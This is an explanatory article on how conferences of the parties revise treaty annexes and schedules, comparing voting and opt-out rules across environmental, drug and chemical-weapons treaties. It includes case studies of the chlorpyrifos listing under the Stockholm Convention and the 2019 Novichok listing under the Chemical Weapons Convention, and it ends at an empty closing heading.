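# Treaty annexes and schedules revised by a conference of the parties

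## What a treaty annex is and how it differs from the treaty text

A treaty annex is a part of a treaty, usually a list or a set of technical rules, that the member states can change by a lighter procedure than the one for the main text. Some treaties use the word schedule or appendix for the same thing. The main text lays down what governments must do about, say, narcotic drugs or endangered species, and the annex names the drugs or the species. To add an item to the annex, and so bring it under the treaty's controls, is to list it. In most modern treaties the power to list belongs to the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of all the states that the treaty binds. (A party is one of those states, or the European Union where it has joined.)

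Governments adopted this arrangement because the things they wanted to control kept changing. Chemists make new drugs and pesticides, and traders who have exhausted one species turn to the next. If the main text named every item, each addition would need a new round of ratifications. Proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence would use the same arrangement for figures that are likely to become outdated quickly, such as the amount of computation that makes a model subject to controls.

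### Ordinary amendments and annex changes

Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and many governments need a vote in parliament to accept one. A change to an annex instead binds every party after a fixed period, except those that object in time, and under some treaties it binds the objectors too.

CITES, the treaty on trade in wild animals and plants, shows how amending an annex differs from amending the treaty text. In the Centre for International Law's *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), two-thirds of the parties voting can amend either the main text or Appendices I and II, the main lists of protected species. A species listing enters into force 90 days after the meeting for every party that has not entered a reservation. A change to the main text enters into force 60 days after two-thirds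 of the parties have deposited their acceptances, and it binds only those that accepted. In April 1983, at Gaborone, the parties adopted an amendment to let bodies such as the European Union join. It entered into force on 29 November 2013, after 54 of the 80 states that had been parties in 1983 had accepted it.

Thirty years is an extreme case. In March 1972 a conference of 97 states adopted the protocol that amended the main drug treaty, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), and the protocol took effect in August 1975.

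The Stockholm Convention, which covers toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, works the same way but with longer periods. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Amendments* page, a change to the main text begins to bind the parties that ratify it 90 days after three-fourths of all parties have done so. A new listing binds each party unless that party states within one year of the official notice that it cannot accept the listing. The 2009 listings entered into force on 26 August 2010, one year after notice, according to the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)*. The conference then amended its lists at each of its next six meetings, up to June 2022, as the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) shows.

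A state can also opt out of this faster procedure. When it joins the Stockholm Convention, it may declare that a new listing will bind it only once it ratifies that listing, so for that state an annex change works much like an ordinary amendment. Canada's dates fit this pattern. Listings that the conference adopted in 2011, 2015, 2017 and 2019 all entered into force for Canada on 1 August 2022, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes A and C of the Stockholm Convention* (2022). The Rotterdam Convention, on trade in hazardous chemicals, offers no such choice for its main list. A listing adopted in May 2023 took effect for all parties, including Canada, on 22 October 2023, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention* (2023).

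The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception in the other direction, because even a change to its main text can bind a state that never ratified the change. Under *Article XV Amendments*, a special conference must adopt the amendment by a majority of all parties, with none voting against. The amendment binds all parties 30 days after every state that voted yes has ratified it, including parties that abstained or did not attend. A government that wants to block it must therefore attend and vote against it. Changes to the convention's list of chemicals need no special conference and, if nobody objects, no vote of the parties.

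Governments accept the lighter procedure partly because they limit what an annex may contain. The Rotterdam Convention's *Amendments* page restricts annexes to "procedural, scientific, technical or administrative matters", and Bangladesh proposed nearly the same words in a draft article for a new convention under the UN Environment Programme. Some annex provisions are still hard to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another, are in an annex but cannot be changed by the lighter procedure. In the Stockholm Convention, the annexes that set the criteria for assessing candidate chemicals can be amended only by consensus, with no opt-out, so the parties can add to the lists more easily than they can change the criteria.

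### The stages of a listing

Nearly every listing goes through the same stages, though their length varies a good deal. The first is a written proposal, usually from a party. Under CITES, the proposal is due 150 days before a meeting, while the Stockholm secretariat must circulate the text six months before.

Experts then review the proposal. The Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions each have a standing committee of experts that checks the proposal against the treaty's criteria and advises the conference. For drugs, the World Health Organization (WHO) does the review. Under the 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances, it sends the deciding body an assessment and recommendations on control measures (*The Convention on Psychotropic Substances*). The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the head of its secretariat 60 days to evaluate a proposal. When the United States, Canada and the Netherlands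 proposed a change to the chemical schedules on 16 October 2018, the other parties received the evaluation in a document dated 14 December (Canada Treaty Series, 2021).

After the deciding body adopts a listing by vote or agreement, a waiting period gives governments time to adjust their own laws. Some treaties let a party opt out during this period by declaring, within a time limit, that the listing will not bind it. Treaties call this declaration an objection, a reservation or a notification of non-acceptance. When the period ends, the listing enters into force for every party that has not opted out. The 1961 drug convention is unusual in having no common waiting period. Under that convention, a decision takes effect for each party on the day it receives notice.

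### Counting the votes

Consensus means that a proposal is adopted without any party formally objecting. It is weaker than unanimity because a government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent, but a single party can still block adoption. A qualified majority is a share above one half that the treaty sets, commonly two-thirds or three-fourths. In most of these treaties, the share is calculated from the parties "present and voting", meaning those that vote yes or no, so abstentions do not count.

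Suppose a treaty has 180 parties, and 150 of them are present at a conference that considers a proposal to list a pesticide. Ninety vote yes, 40 vote no and 20 abstain, which leaves 130 votes to count if abstentions are excluded. Under a two-thirds rule the proposal needs 87 yes votes and passes with three to spare. Under a three-fourths rule it needs 98 and fails by eight. If the rule were two-thirds of all parties, it would need 120 and fail by 30. Under consensus it fails if any of the 40 objects.

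If ten of the opponents abstain instead, only 120 votes count. Three-fourths of 120 is 90, so the proposal passes without gaining any supporters. Under a three-fourths rule, each no vote must be offset by three yes votes, so persuading one opponent to abstain helps as much as gaining three new supporters.

If a treaty with 180 parties gives them a year to opt out of a new annex listing, and six do, the listing binds the other 174, including the 30 that did not attend the meeting where 90 states voted to adopt it. If the same 90 states had instead adopted an amendment to the main text, and the treaty required three-fourths of the parties to ratify it, the amendment would not take effect until 135 had done so.

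Most treaties tell the parties to try for consensus first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, the chairman defers a contested vote for 24 hours and tries to bring the delegates to consensus before a two-thirds vote can go ahead. A vote also needs a legal basis. According to *Rules of procedure*, a factsheet from SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment body, the parties to the Stockholm Convention never agreed on a general voting rule for questions of substance. They can vote on listing a chemical because the treaty's own articles provide for it.

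### What a listing does

The effect of listing differs from treaty to treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it mainly determines which factories must make declarations and admit inspectors. The treaty forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, and the NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, says that inspections also cover some plants making unlisted chemicals. Under CITES, trade in an Appendix I species requires both an export and an import permit, and the importer's authorities must be satisfied that the purpose is not primarily commercial. Appendix II species normally need only an export permit, granted on scientific advice that the export will not harm the species' survival. Rotterdam listing obliges exporters to respect the importing country's informed decision on whether to accept a chemical, but the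 chemical remains legal. Only the Stockholm Convention and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, use their lists chiefly to end or reduce production and use.

It would be reasonable to expect strict consequences to go with strict voting rules. The table gives little support for that.

| Treaty | What is listed | Who decides | Majority | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Toxic chemicals and their precursors, in three schedules | The parties, by silence, on the Executive Council's recommendation; the conference if a party objects | No objection within 90 days; otherwise consensus, then two-thirds present and voting | No |
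| Stockholm Convention (2001) | Persistent organic pollutants, in Annexes A, B and C | Conference of the parties | Consensus; three-fourths present and voting as a last resort | Yes, within one year |
| Rotterdam Convention (1998) | Hazardous chemicals and pesticides in trade, in Annex III | Conference of the parties | Consensus only | No |
| CITES (1973) | Animal and plant species, in Appendices I and II | Conference of the parties, or a postal procedure between meetings | Two-thirds present and voting | Yes, within 90 days |
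| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) | Narcotic drugs, in four schedules | Commission on Narcotic Drugs, on WHO advice | Simple majority of commission members present and voting | No; a party can ask for a review |
| Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) | Psychotropic substances, in four schedules | Commission on Narcotic Drugs, on WHO advice | Two-thirds of all commission members | Partial, within 180 days; minimum controls still apply |
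| Whaling convention (1946) | Protected whales, catch limits, seasons and waters, in one Schedule | International Whaling Commission, where every party has a seat | Three-fourths of members voting | Yes, normally within 90 days |
| Montreal Protocol (1987): new substance | Gases that damage the ozone layer or replace those that do | Meeting of the parties | Consensus; two-thirds present and voting as a last resort; then ratification | Binds only states that ratify |
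| Montreal Protocol: tighter limits on a listed substance | Production and consumption limits | Meeting of the parties | Consensus; then two-thirds present and voting, with majorities among both developing and other countries | No |

The Rotterdam Convention has the hardest rule to satisfy for adding a listing, even though its listings only trigger an exchange of information and a consent procedure. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a simple majority can put a drug under criminal and licensing controls worldwide.

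The two drug treaties also differ from the others in who decides. Decisions fall to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which LegaCarta's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* places under the UN Economic and Social Council. The Council elects the commission's 53 member states, so most parties to the treaties have no vote. The commission's rules of procedure set the simple majority for the 1961 schedules, while the 1971 treaty itself sets the two-thirds rule. The Montreal Protocol needs two lines because its parties require a true amendment to add a new gas and use the quick procedure only to tighten limits on gases already in the annexes.

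### From the League of Nations to the conference of the parties

The drug treaties came first. In *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, Boister traces international drug control back to the Shanghai Opium Commission of 1909 and counts nine treaties and agreements that preceded the Single Convention. Some of these already had a way to add drugs. The 1925 Opium Convention allowed the League of Nations' Health Committee to recommend controls on a further drug, but the recommendation applied only between governments that accepted it. Under a 1931 convention, a new derivative of opium or coca came under control for all parties if medical experts found it addictive. A 1948 protocol extended this to synthetic drugs and made the WHO responsible for the finding. Experts had more say in the decision under these early treaties, and governments less, than under most later ones.

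The whaling convention of 1946 let a commission of governments amend its schedule by a three-fourths vote, and gave governments a right to object. Fitzmaurice (2023), reporting to the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, dates the conference of the parties as a standing institution to the environmental treaties that followed the 1972 Stockholm Conference on the Human Environment. She writes that governments created these conferences to manage the treaties more efficiently and flexibly, and made them the supreme organ of each treaty.

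### Whether the changes rest on consent

International law traditionally holds that a state owes only the treaty obligations it has accepted. Yet a listing can bind a government that voted against it or was absent, and lawyers have argued over how to reconcile this with the principle of consent. In *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements* (2000), Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein argued that conferences of the parties, with their secretariats and expert bodies, differ from traditional international organisations and have developed new methods of governance, including powers to develop the content of their own treaties. In "COPing with Consent" (2002), Jutta Brunnée asked what role formal consent can still play in such a system and emphasized the process through which the parties make rules together. Scott is more conservative in *The Dynamic Evolution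 of International Environmental Law*. She accepts that these innovations push at the boundaries of treaty law but sees no significant departure from consent, and then asks whether there should be one.

The usual defence of the traditional view is that states consented earlier, since a state that ratified CITES also ratified its listing procedure. How convincing this is depends on what a state can still refuse. Under Stockholm, CITES and the whaling convention, it can reject each listing after the vote. Under Rotterdam, it can block the listing beforehand, which is why the lack of an opt-out there matters so little. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has neither protection once a dispute reaches the conference, because two-thirds of those voting can bind the rest. The same is true of the Montreal Protocol's tighter limits. In these cases a state consented once to a procedure, perhaps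 under a government long out of office, for items nobody had yet thought of. The argument is weakest for the 1961 drug convention, because fewer than a third of its 186 parties can sit on the commission at any one time and a simple majority of those voting is enough. An outvoted or absent party can only ask the Economic and Social Council to review the decision.

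## How a candidate is proposed and tested against criteria

Of the treaties compared above, the Stockholm Convention has the most detailed test. Some of its criteria are numerical, and its expert committee reviews each chemical in three stages. The test reflects the kind of harm the treaty covers. A persistent organic pollutant (POP) stays in the environment for months or years, builds up in animals and people, travels far from where it was used, and does damage where it arrives. A pesticide that is very poisonous but breaks down in the field where it was sprayed is a matter for national regulators.

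### From proposal to decision

Under Article 8 of the Stockholm Convention, any party can propose a chemical. The secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information and passes it to the POPs Review Committee. Governments in the five UN regional groups nominate the committee's 31 members, who sit as experts and not as national delegates, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26–30 September 2022* (2022), from a service that reports on UN environmental talks. The review then runs as follows:

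1. The committee screens the proposal against four criteria in Annex D: persistence, bioaccumulation (build-up in living things), potential for long-range transport, and adverse effects. If it is not satisfied, it sets the proposal aside. Any party may resubmit it, and if the committee sets it aside again, that party can ask the conference to order the review to continue.
2. If the chemical passes, the committee drafts a risk profile under Annex E, using data from governments and observers on production, releases, toxicity and measured levels. It must then decide whether the chemical is likely, as a result of its long-range transport, to cause significant harm "such that global action is warranted".
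3. If the answer is yes, the committee prepares a risk management evaluation under Annex F. This covers the possible controls, the cost and availability of alternatives, and the effects on society. Economic considerations enter the review only here.
4. The committee recommends whether the conference should list the chemical and in which annex: A for elimination, B for restriction, C for substances that industry releases unintentionally.
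5. The conference decides, by consensus or, failing that, by a three-fourths vote.

The committee also tries for consensus, but if that fails, Article 19 allows a decision by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Observers cannot vote, but they can speak and submit evidence. The 104 observers at the September 2022 meeting included pesticide and chemical manufacturers, Arctic Indigenous organisations, campaign groups, and governments without a member on the committee.

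### The numbers in Annex D

Three of the four screening criteria in Annex D of the Stockholm Convention include a numerical threshold, but each of the three can also be met in at least one way that does not depend on the threshold.

| Criterion | Numerical test | Other evidence that can satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or in sediment | Evidence that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify concern |
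| Bioaccumulation | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water; if no such data exist, log Kow above 5 | High accumulation in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from living things |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for chemicals that travel significantly by air | Levels of potential concern in distant places, or monitoring data showing that transport may have occurred |
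| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm, or toxicity data that indicate a potential for harm |

A half-life is the time in which half of a chemical breaks down. If a substance has a half-life of six months in soil, a quarter of it remains after a year, so a farmer who sprays every season adds to what is already there. The half-life threshold is much shorter for air because wind can carry a chemical a long way in a few days. At 5 metres per second, air travels about 2,200 kilometres in five days, after which about 18% of a chemical with a two-day half-life would remain.

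The bioaccumulation figures measure how strongly a chemical moves from water into living tissue. Log Kow is the substitute when no animal data exist. It is based on a laboratory measurement of how a chemical divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that chemists use as a stand-in for fat. A log Kow of 5 means the chemical is 100,000 times more concentrated in the octanol than in the water.

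Sometimes these figures are nearly decisive. In September 2022 the committee considered medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, industrial chemicals that make plastics flexible. The United Kingdom's expert reported a log Kow above 5 for every constituent and laboratory concentration factors above 5,000 at every chain length, and said the chemicals had been found in the Arctic, the Antarctic and the Tibetan plateau. An industry association called the bioaccumulation data limited, and an observer from China wanted some chain lengths re-examined. The committee adopted the risk profile that week, and the hardest argument was about which mixtures to include.

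A chemical often has several half-life figures that disagree. Microbes and sunlight cause much of its breakdown, so its half-life can be several times longer in frozen ground than in a warm, wet field. Annex D does not specify a temperature, acidity or test method for half-lives, so experts can accept the six-month threshold and still disagree about whether a chemical meets it, because they disagree about which soil should count.

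The *Pesticide Registration Toolkit*, an online guide from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, offers regulators a tool for identifying highly hazardous pesticides that covers only persistence and bioaccumulation. The guide calls the criteria for transport and adverse effects "to some extent subjective" and leaves them to the regulator. This is slightly too strong, since Annex D gives a two-day half-life in air for transport. But that figure matters only where the case rests on the chemical's properties or on models, because measurements from distant places can satisfy the transport criterion on their own.

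### Chlorpyrifos, 2022 to 2025

Farmers use the insecticide chlorpyrifos on many crops, and builders use it against termites. It was the first organophosphate to come before the POPs Review Committee, and chemists have not traditionally regarded that family of pesticides as persistent. The European Union proposed it, according to the committee's *Chlorpyrifos*, and in January 2022 the committee agreed that it met all four screening criteria.

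The dispute came at the risk profile, in Rome that September. Caren Rauert, the German member who had drafted it, reported very high toxicity to aquatic wildlife and residues in polar bears, ringed seals and human breast milk. She acknowledged that the half-life varied with the acidity of water and with soil conditions. Members from four countries questioned parts of the evidence:

- Ved Prakash Mishra (India) pointed out that chlorpyrifos has a half-life of 14 hours as a gas and said that nobody had shown how it reached remote areas.
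- Salah Soliman (Egypt) suggested that it was not persistent under ordinary conditions and called the levels in remote regions insignificant for health and the environment.
- Kazuhide Kimbara (Japan) cited a Japanese study that found no bioaccumulation.
- John Mumbo (Kenya) cited a study in which the compound disappeared in under 30 days, and asked for more data from the tropics.

Mishra's 14-hour half-life is well short of the two-day mark. At that rate, less than 0.3% of the gas would remain after five days in the air. But Timo Seppälä of Finland and Christina Tolfsen of Norway found the monitoring evidence convincing, because chlorpyrifos had turned up in remote regions with no local source. The short half-life and the remote residues can both be correct. Laboratory half-lives for gases usually describe reaction with hydroxyl radicals, which sunlight produces and which are scarce in the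 Arctic winter. A chemical attached to dust can also last longer than a free gas. Where a measured residue and a calculated half-life conflict, the residue is better evidence that transport happens, though it does not show that the amount is harmful.

By the end of the week, the disagreement had narrowed to whether chlorpyrifos was likely to cause harm far from its sources. Members agreed that it was toxic and that researchers had detected it in remote places, but several did not accept that the amounts there were likely to cause significant adverse effects. Those who wanted to proceed noted that the EU's food safety agency had been unable to set any safe level of exposure. If no exposure is safe, detection in Arctic food is enough to show likely harm. Otherwise the committee needs an estimate of the dose, and detecting ever smaller traces with better instruments does not help.

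The committee deferred its decision by a year and asked for more information on effects from long-range transport. Article 8 provides for only two outcomes at this stage, proceeding or setting the proposal aside, so deferral is the committee's own practice. An observer from Austria doubted that more data would change anyone's mind. Members recorded in the decision that the screening criteria were met, so that the next meeting would not reopen the question.

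In October 2023, with 27 members present, the committee adopted the risk profile and concluded that global action was warranted, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Outcomes of the 19th meeting of the POPs Review Committee* (2023). India's government disagreed. AgriBusiness Global's *India*, a trade-press article, lists the government's reasons, including that temperatures from 10°C to over 50°C break the chemical down quickly in Indian soil and water. That may well be true of Indian fields, but it is a weaker argument against a global listing, because the treaty covers where the chemical ends up as well as where farmers apply it.

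The committee considered the risk management evaluation in September 2024. Rauert reported that 42 countries had banned chlorpyrifos and that alternatives existed for every use. An observer from China replied that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The committee recommended elimination with a short list of exempted uses. The members from Cameroon and Sierra Leone wanted cotton and maize on that list, and the Cameroonian member had his reservations recorded.

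The conference of the parties listed chlorpyrifos in Annex A in Geneva in May 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) dates the decision to 4 May, while PAN International (2025), a network that campaigns against hazardous pesticides, puts it on a Friday, which would be 2 May. PAN International also counts 22 exempted uses, where the committee had recommended seven. In the same fortnight, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention failed to agree on listing chlorpyrifos because Russia disputed that it met that treaty's criteria.

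### Missing data and the precautionary wording

Under Article 8, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not prevent the proposal from proceeding" at the risk profile stage. The conference must make the final decision "in a precautionary manner", taking account of the committee's recommendation and any uncertainty in it.

In the 2022 debate on chlorpyrifos, the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit across the Arctic, quoted the precautionary instruction. Jianxin Hu, the Chinese member, answered that if the committee relied on precaution in this way, every chemical that reached the risk profile would go forward. He had a point about the text, because the committee must still find that significant harm is likely, and the instruction sets no threshold for how likely. It bars the committee from stopping a proposal merely because some uncertainty remains, as it nearly always does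 in toxicology.

In practice the wording has been most useful where experts can infer an untested chemical's properties from those of a close relative. The long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, a family of very durable industrial chemicals, came before the committee as a group with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, but members had reliable data only for chains of up to 18. Kimbara questioned extending the conclusions to the longer ones, since tests suggested that toxicity fell as chains lengthened. The drafter, Andrew Beyak of Canada, replied that the working group had followed international standards for such inferences. The committee accepted the whole range, and the conference listed the group in 2025.

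The committee has been more cautious when evidence linking transport to harm is missing. Members held back Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, in January 2021 because they disagreed about the evidence of adverse effects, and passed it a year later. After chlorpyrifos, the committee also held back a group of brominated dioxins and furans. It deferred their risk profile at its twenty-first meeting to collect more information on the link between transport and harm, according to IISD, which publishes the *Bulletin*. So the precautionary sentence has not removed the need for evidence of harm at a distance when a chemical is contested, and a lack of that evidence usually leads to a year's delay.

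In 2021, committee members agreed that UV-328, a UV stabiliser added to plastics, met the screening criteria, although some doubted that drifting plastic and seabirds were a real means of transport. The committee began writing guidance on how to apply the transport criterion to such routes only after it had passed the chemical.

### Votes in the committee

If a member keeps objecting, the committee can vote. It voted on endosulfan, another insecticide, at all three stages. In 2008 a majority found that it met the screening criteria, and majorities later approved the risk profile and the risk management evaluation. The conference listed endosulfan in 2011. When all 31 members vote, 21 votes are enough, so a few opponents can delay the committee's recommendation to list a chemical but cannot block it indefinitely.

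According to the *Bulletin*, the conference had listed all 22 chemicals that the committee had recommended by September 2024, and it listed three more recommended chemicals in 2025. This is good evidence that governments treat the committee's review as the real decision on whether a chemical belongs on the list. It is weaker evidence that they find the science convincing, because deferral keeps the most disputed chemicals away from the conference until opposition has softened, and a government that dislikes a listing can ask for exemptions instead of blocking it, as many did over chlorpyrifos.

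### Criteria in other treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's guidelines for Schedule 1, its most tightly controlled list, governments must consider whether a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. They must also consider whether it poses a high risk for another reason, such as a structure close to that of a chemical already on the schedule, and whether it has little or no peaceful use. The guidelines contain no numbers and do not say how much weight each consideration carries. This matters less than it would in the Stockholm Convention, because the ban on chemical weapons applies whether or not a chemical is listed.

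CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, uses criteria that the parties adopted in 1994 as Resolution Conf. 9.24 and have revised since. To qualify for Appendix I, a species must meet at least one biological criterion (a small wild population, a restricted range, or a marked decline) and must be one that trade affects or may affect. An annex to the resolution gives figures such as fewer than 5,000 individuals for a small population in some slow-breeding species, or a decline of half or more within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. The resolution describes the 5,000 figure as a guideline, not a threshold, and states that no single number could suit all species. Under the resolution, when a species' status is uncertain, parties should act in its best interest and take measures in proportion to the expected risk.

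The CITES trade criterion is the hardest to quantify. Counting animals is difficult but possible, whereas showing that trade would affect them requires a judgement about how buyers and poachers will behave. The Stockholm committee has the same difficulty linking a chemical's transport to harm. The Rotterdam Convention avoids the problem by requiring instead that at least two countries in different regions have already banned or severely restricted a chemical on adequate evidence.

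### Numerical tests and expert judgement

Numerical criteria are useful mainly because they narrow the argument. A government preparing a proposal under the Stockholm Convention knows what to measure, and an opponent has to challenge a half-life or a test method instead of just calling the chemical useful. Numerical criteria also let experts settle easy questions quickly. The Convention's review committee screened chlorpyrifos at a single meeting, then needed two more to weigh the evidence as a whole.

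Members may reopen a settled issue even when the criteria are numerical. In the 2022 debate, they kept returning to persistence, which they had settled eight months earlier, despite reminders from the chair of the working session. The *Bulletin*'s analysts attributed this to the shift from four separate findings to a single judgement of risk. Someone who doubts the overall risk will naturally re-examine the findings behind it.

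Manufacturers can also get around a fixed cut-off by switching to similar chemicals outside it. After the parties listed short-chain chlorinated paraffins in 2017, producers shifted to the medium-chain kind, according to Alaska Community Action on Toxics, a campaign group that attended the committee. It cited a study in which medium-chain chemicals exceeded short-chain ones in 75% of samples from around the world. The proposal to list medium-chain paraffins raised the same problem, because it covered mixtures with at least 45% chlorine by weight. The Belgian member, Valentina Bertato, argued that mixtures at 40% could be just as persistent. The United Kingdom had chosen 45% because it was unsure how to interpret a study of the lower levels, and the committee kept to the scope of the proposal. When a cut-off is set because data below it are lacking, readers can easily take it to mean that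 everything below it is safe.

Numerical tests also favour those with laboratories. In 2024 the chair, Peter Dawson, told members that exemptions needed a scientific basis and cited China's submissions as an example. Mumbo asked how members from countries without that capacity could provide one. A health board from Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec, had made a similar complaint from the opposite side in 2022, saying the burden of proof fell on Arctic peoples, who bore the risk and received none of the benefit.

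The case for relying on judgement instead depends on who is judging. Stockholm committee members are meant to speak as individual experts. Yet when Sierra Leone's member, Bondi Nyuma Gevao, asked for an exemption for maize, he openly told the committee that he represented 52 countries and was still waiting for details from his ministry. Food security is a legitimate concern at that stage. But if members can bring their governments' positions into the economic stage, they can also bring them into the risk profile, which the treaty limits to harm. Published thresholds at least let outsiders compare a member's position with the data.

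## Approval unless a state objects: the Chemical Weapons Convention

When the executive body of the Chemical Weapons Convention recommends a change to the convention's list of chemicals, the change becomes final after 90 days unless a party objects. No standing expert committee has to approve a chemical before governments can list it. The list stayed the same from 1997, when the convention took effect, until November 2019, when governments added the Novichok nerve agents after a poisoning in England.

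### The general purpose criterion and the three schedules

Under Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons. Article II defines those weapons by purpose, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion, so the ban also covers unlisted chemicals. According to the extracts in the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026), the definition covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes.

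Chlorine is the usual example. Water companies use it to disinfect supplies and it appears in none of the schedules, but a government that puts it in a shell has made a chemical weapon. The criterion also limits parties to the types and quantities of chemicals that fit permitted purposes, which include industry, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

The three schedules determine which plants and laboratories come under routine checks. According to NACWC, the negotiators chose the chemicals for their toxicity, history of use in war and commercial utility. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes Schedule 1 as containing the most toxic agents that states have developed or used as weapons, along with the main ingredients for the last step in making them. Schedule 2 covers dangerous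 chemicals with modest commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. Declaration and inspection rules are strictest for Schedule 1, and a party may keep only small quantities of those chemicals for a few purposes.

Listing also restricts trade. A treaty summary on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, mentions limits on transferring certain chemicals to states outside the convention. Parties may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to these states, and a party that receives one from another party may not pass it on. A ban on sending them Schedule 2 chemicals began in 2000, and for Schedule 3 chemicals the importing government must certify the end use. These limits matter less now that the convention has 193 parties and only four states remain outside it.

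Listing a chemical makes a breach easier to prove. An accuser has to show what a government intended to do with an unlisted chemical, whereas an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical breaks the rules whatever the intention.

### The procedure in Article XV

Under Article XV, paragraph 4, of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every change to the list of chemicals follows the treaty's procedure for administrative and technical matters. Any party may send a proposal to the Director-General, who heads the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Director-General circulates the proposal to all parties and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.

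The Executive Council, made up of 41 states elected by the parties, then recommends adoption or rejection. Decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. Its deadline is 90 days from receipt of the proposal, so it may have only a month left once the evaluation arrives.

The recommendation goes to every party, and they have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, whether it was to adopt or to reject the change. No party has to vote or ratify anything, so a government that does nothing has in effect agreed. An approved change binds all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them of the approval, unless the Council or the conference sets another period. An uncontested listing should therefore take about a year at most, with 90 days for the Council, 90 days for objections and 180 days before the change takes effect.

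If any party objects, the proposal is no longer approved by default and goes to the next session of the conference, which must treat it as a matter of substance. If the delegates cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. Delegates used this rule at the 2019 session to pass the OPCW's budget over the opposition of Russia and China. McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* records 106 votes for, 19 against and 17 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the budget needed 84 of 125 votes.

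A single state can delay a listing by objecting, but defeating it takes more than a third of the votes cast. The length of the delay depends on when the state objects, because the conference normally meets once a year, in late November. An objection in April postpones the decision by seven months, and one in early November by a few weeks.

### Two proposals after Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. In April, OPCW laboratories confirmed the British identification of the chemical. On 30 June the same chemical poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

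Chemists had known of the Novichoks by reputation for years. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board looked into them in 2011, but, as Kelle recounts, the published structures contradicted one another and nobody could verify any toxicity data. Any list that depends on published science has this weakness, since a government with a secret weapon has strong reasons not to publish.

Guatemala was the first party to raise the possibility of changing the schedules, on 4 April 2018. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft a change. Neither step started the procedure, because that requires a formal proposal from a party. The first came on 16 October, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1.

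Russia submitted its own list of five groups of chemicals at the end of November. Two proposals then went through the Article XV procedure a few weeks apart.

| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
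| Objection | 90 days | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference decision | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted in modified form |
| Entry into force | 180 days after notice | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Council approved the joint proposal by consensus on the last of its 90 days. Russia dissociated itself, which put its disagreement on record without blocking the decision. Blocking it would have achieved little, because 28 members could have carried the proposal in a vote. According to *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019), Canada's ambassador, Sabine Nolke, said that listing would bring the Novichoks under declaration and verification, while the Russian mission called the proposal politically motivated.

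The Russian proposal failed in the Council because of its fifth group, which the OPCW's secretariat did not think met the guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia had submitted the five groups as a package and, a Canadian diplomat told Sanders-Zakre, refused to remove the fifth. The Russian embassy blamed "politicized causes" for the result.

Both recommendations would have become final if no party had objected. Russia objected to the approval of the joint proposal 85 days after the Council recommended it. Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian proposal the same day, so that proposal also remained under consideration.

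### Why both lists passed

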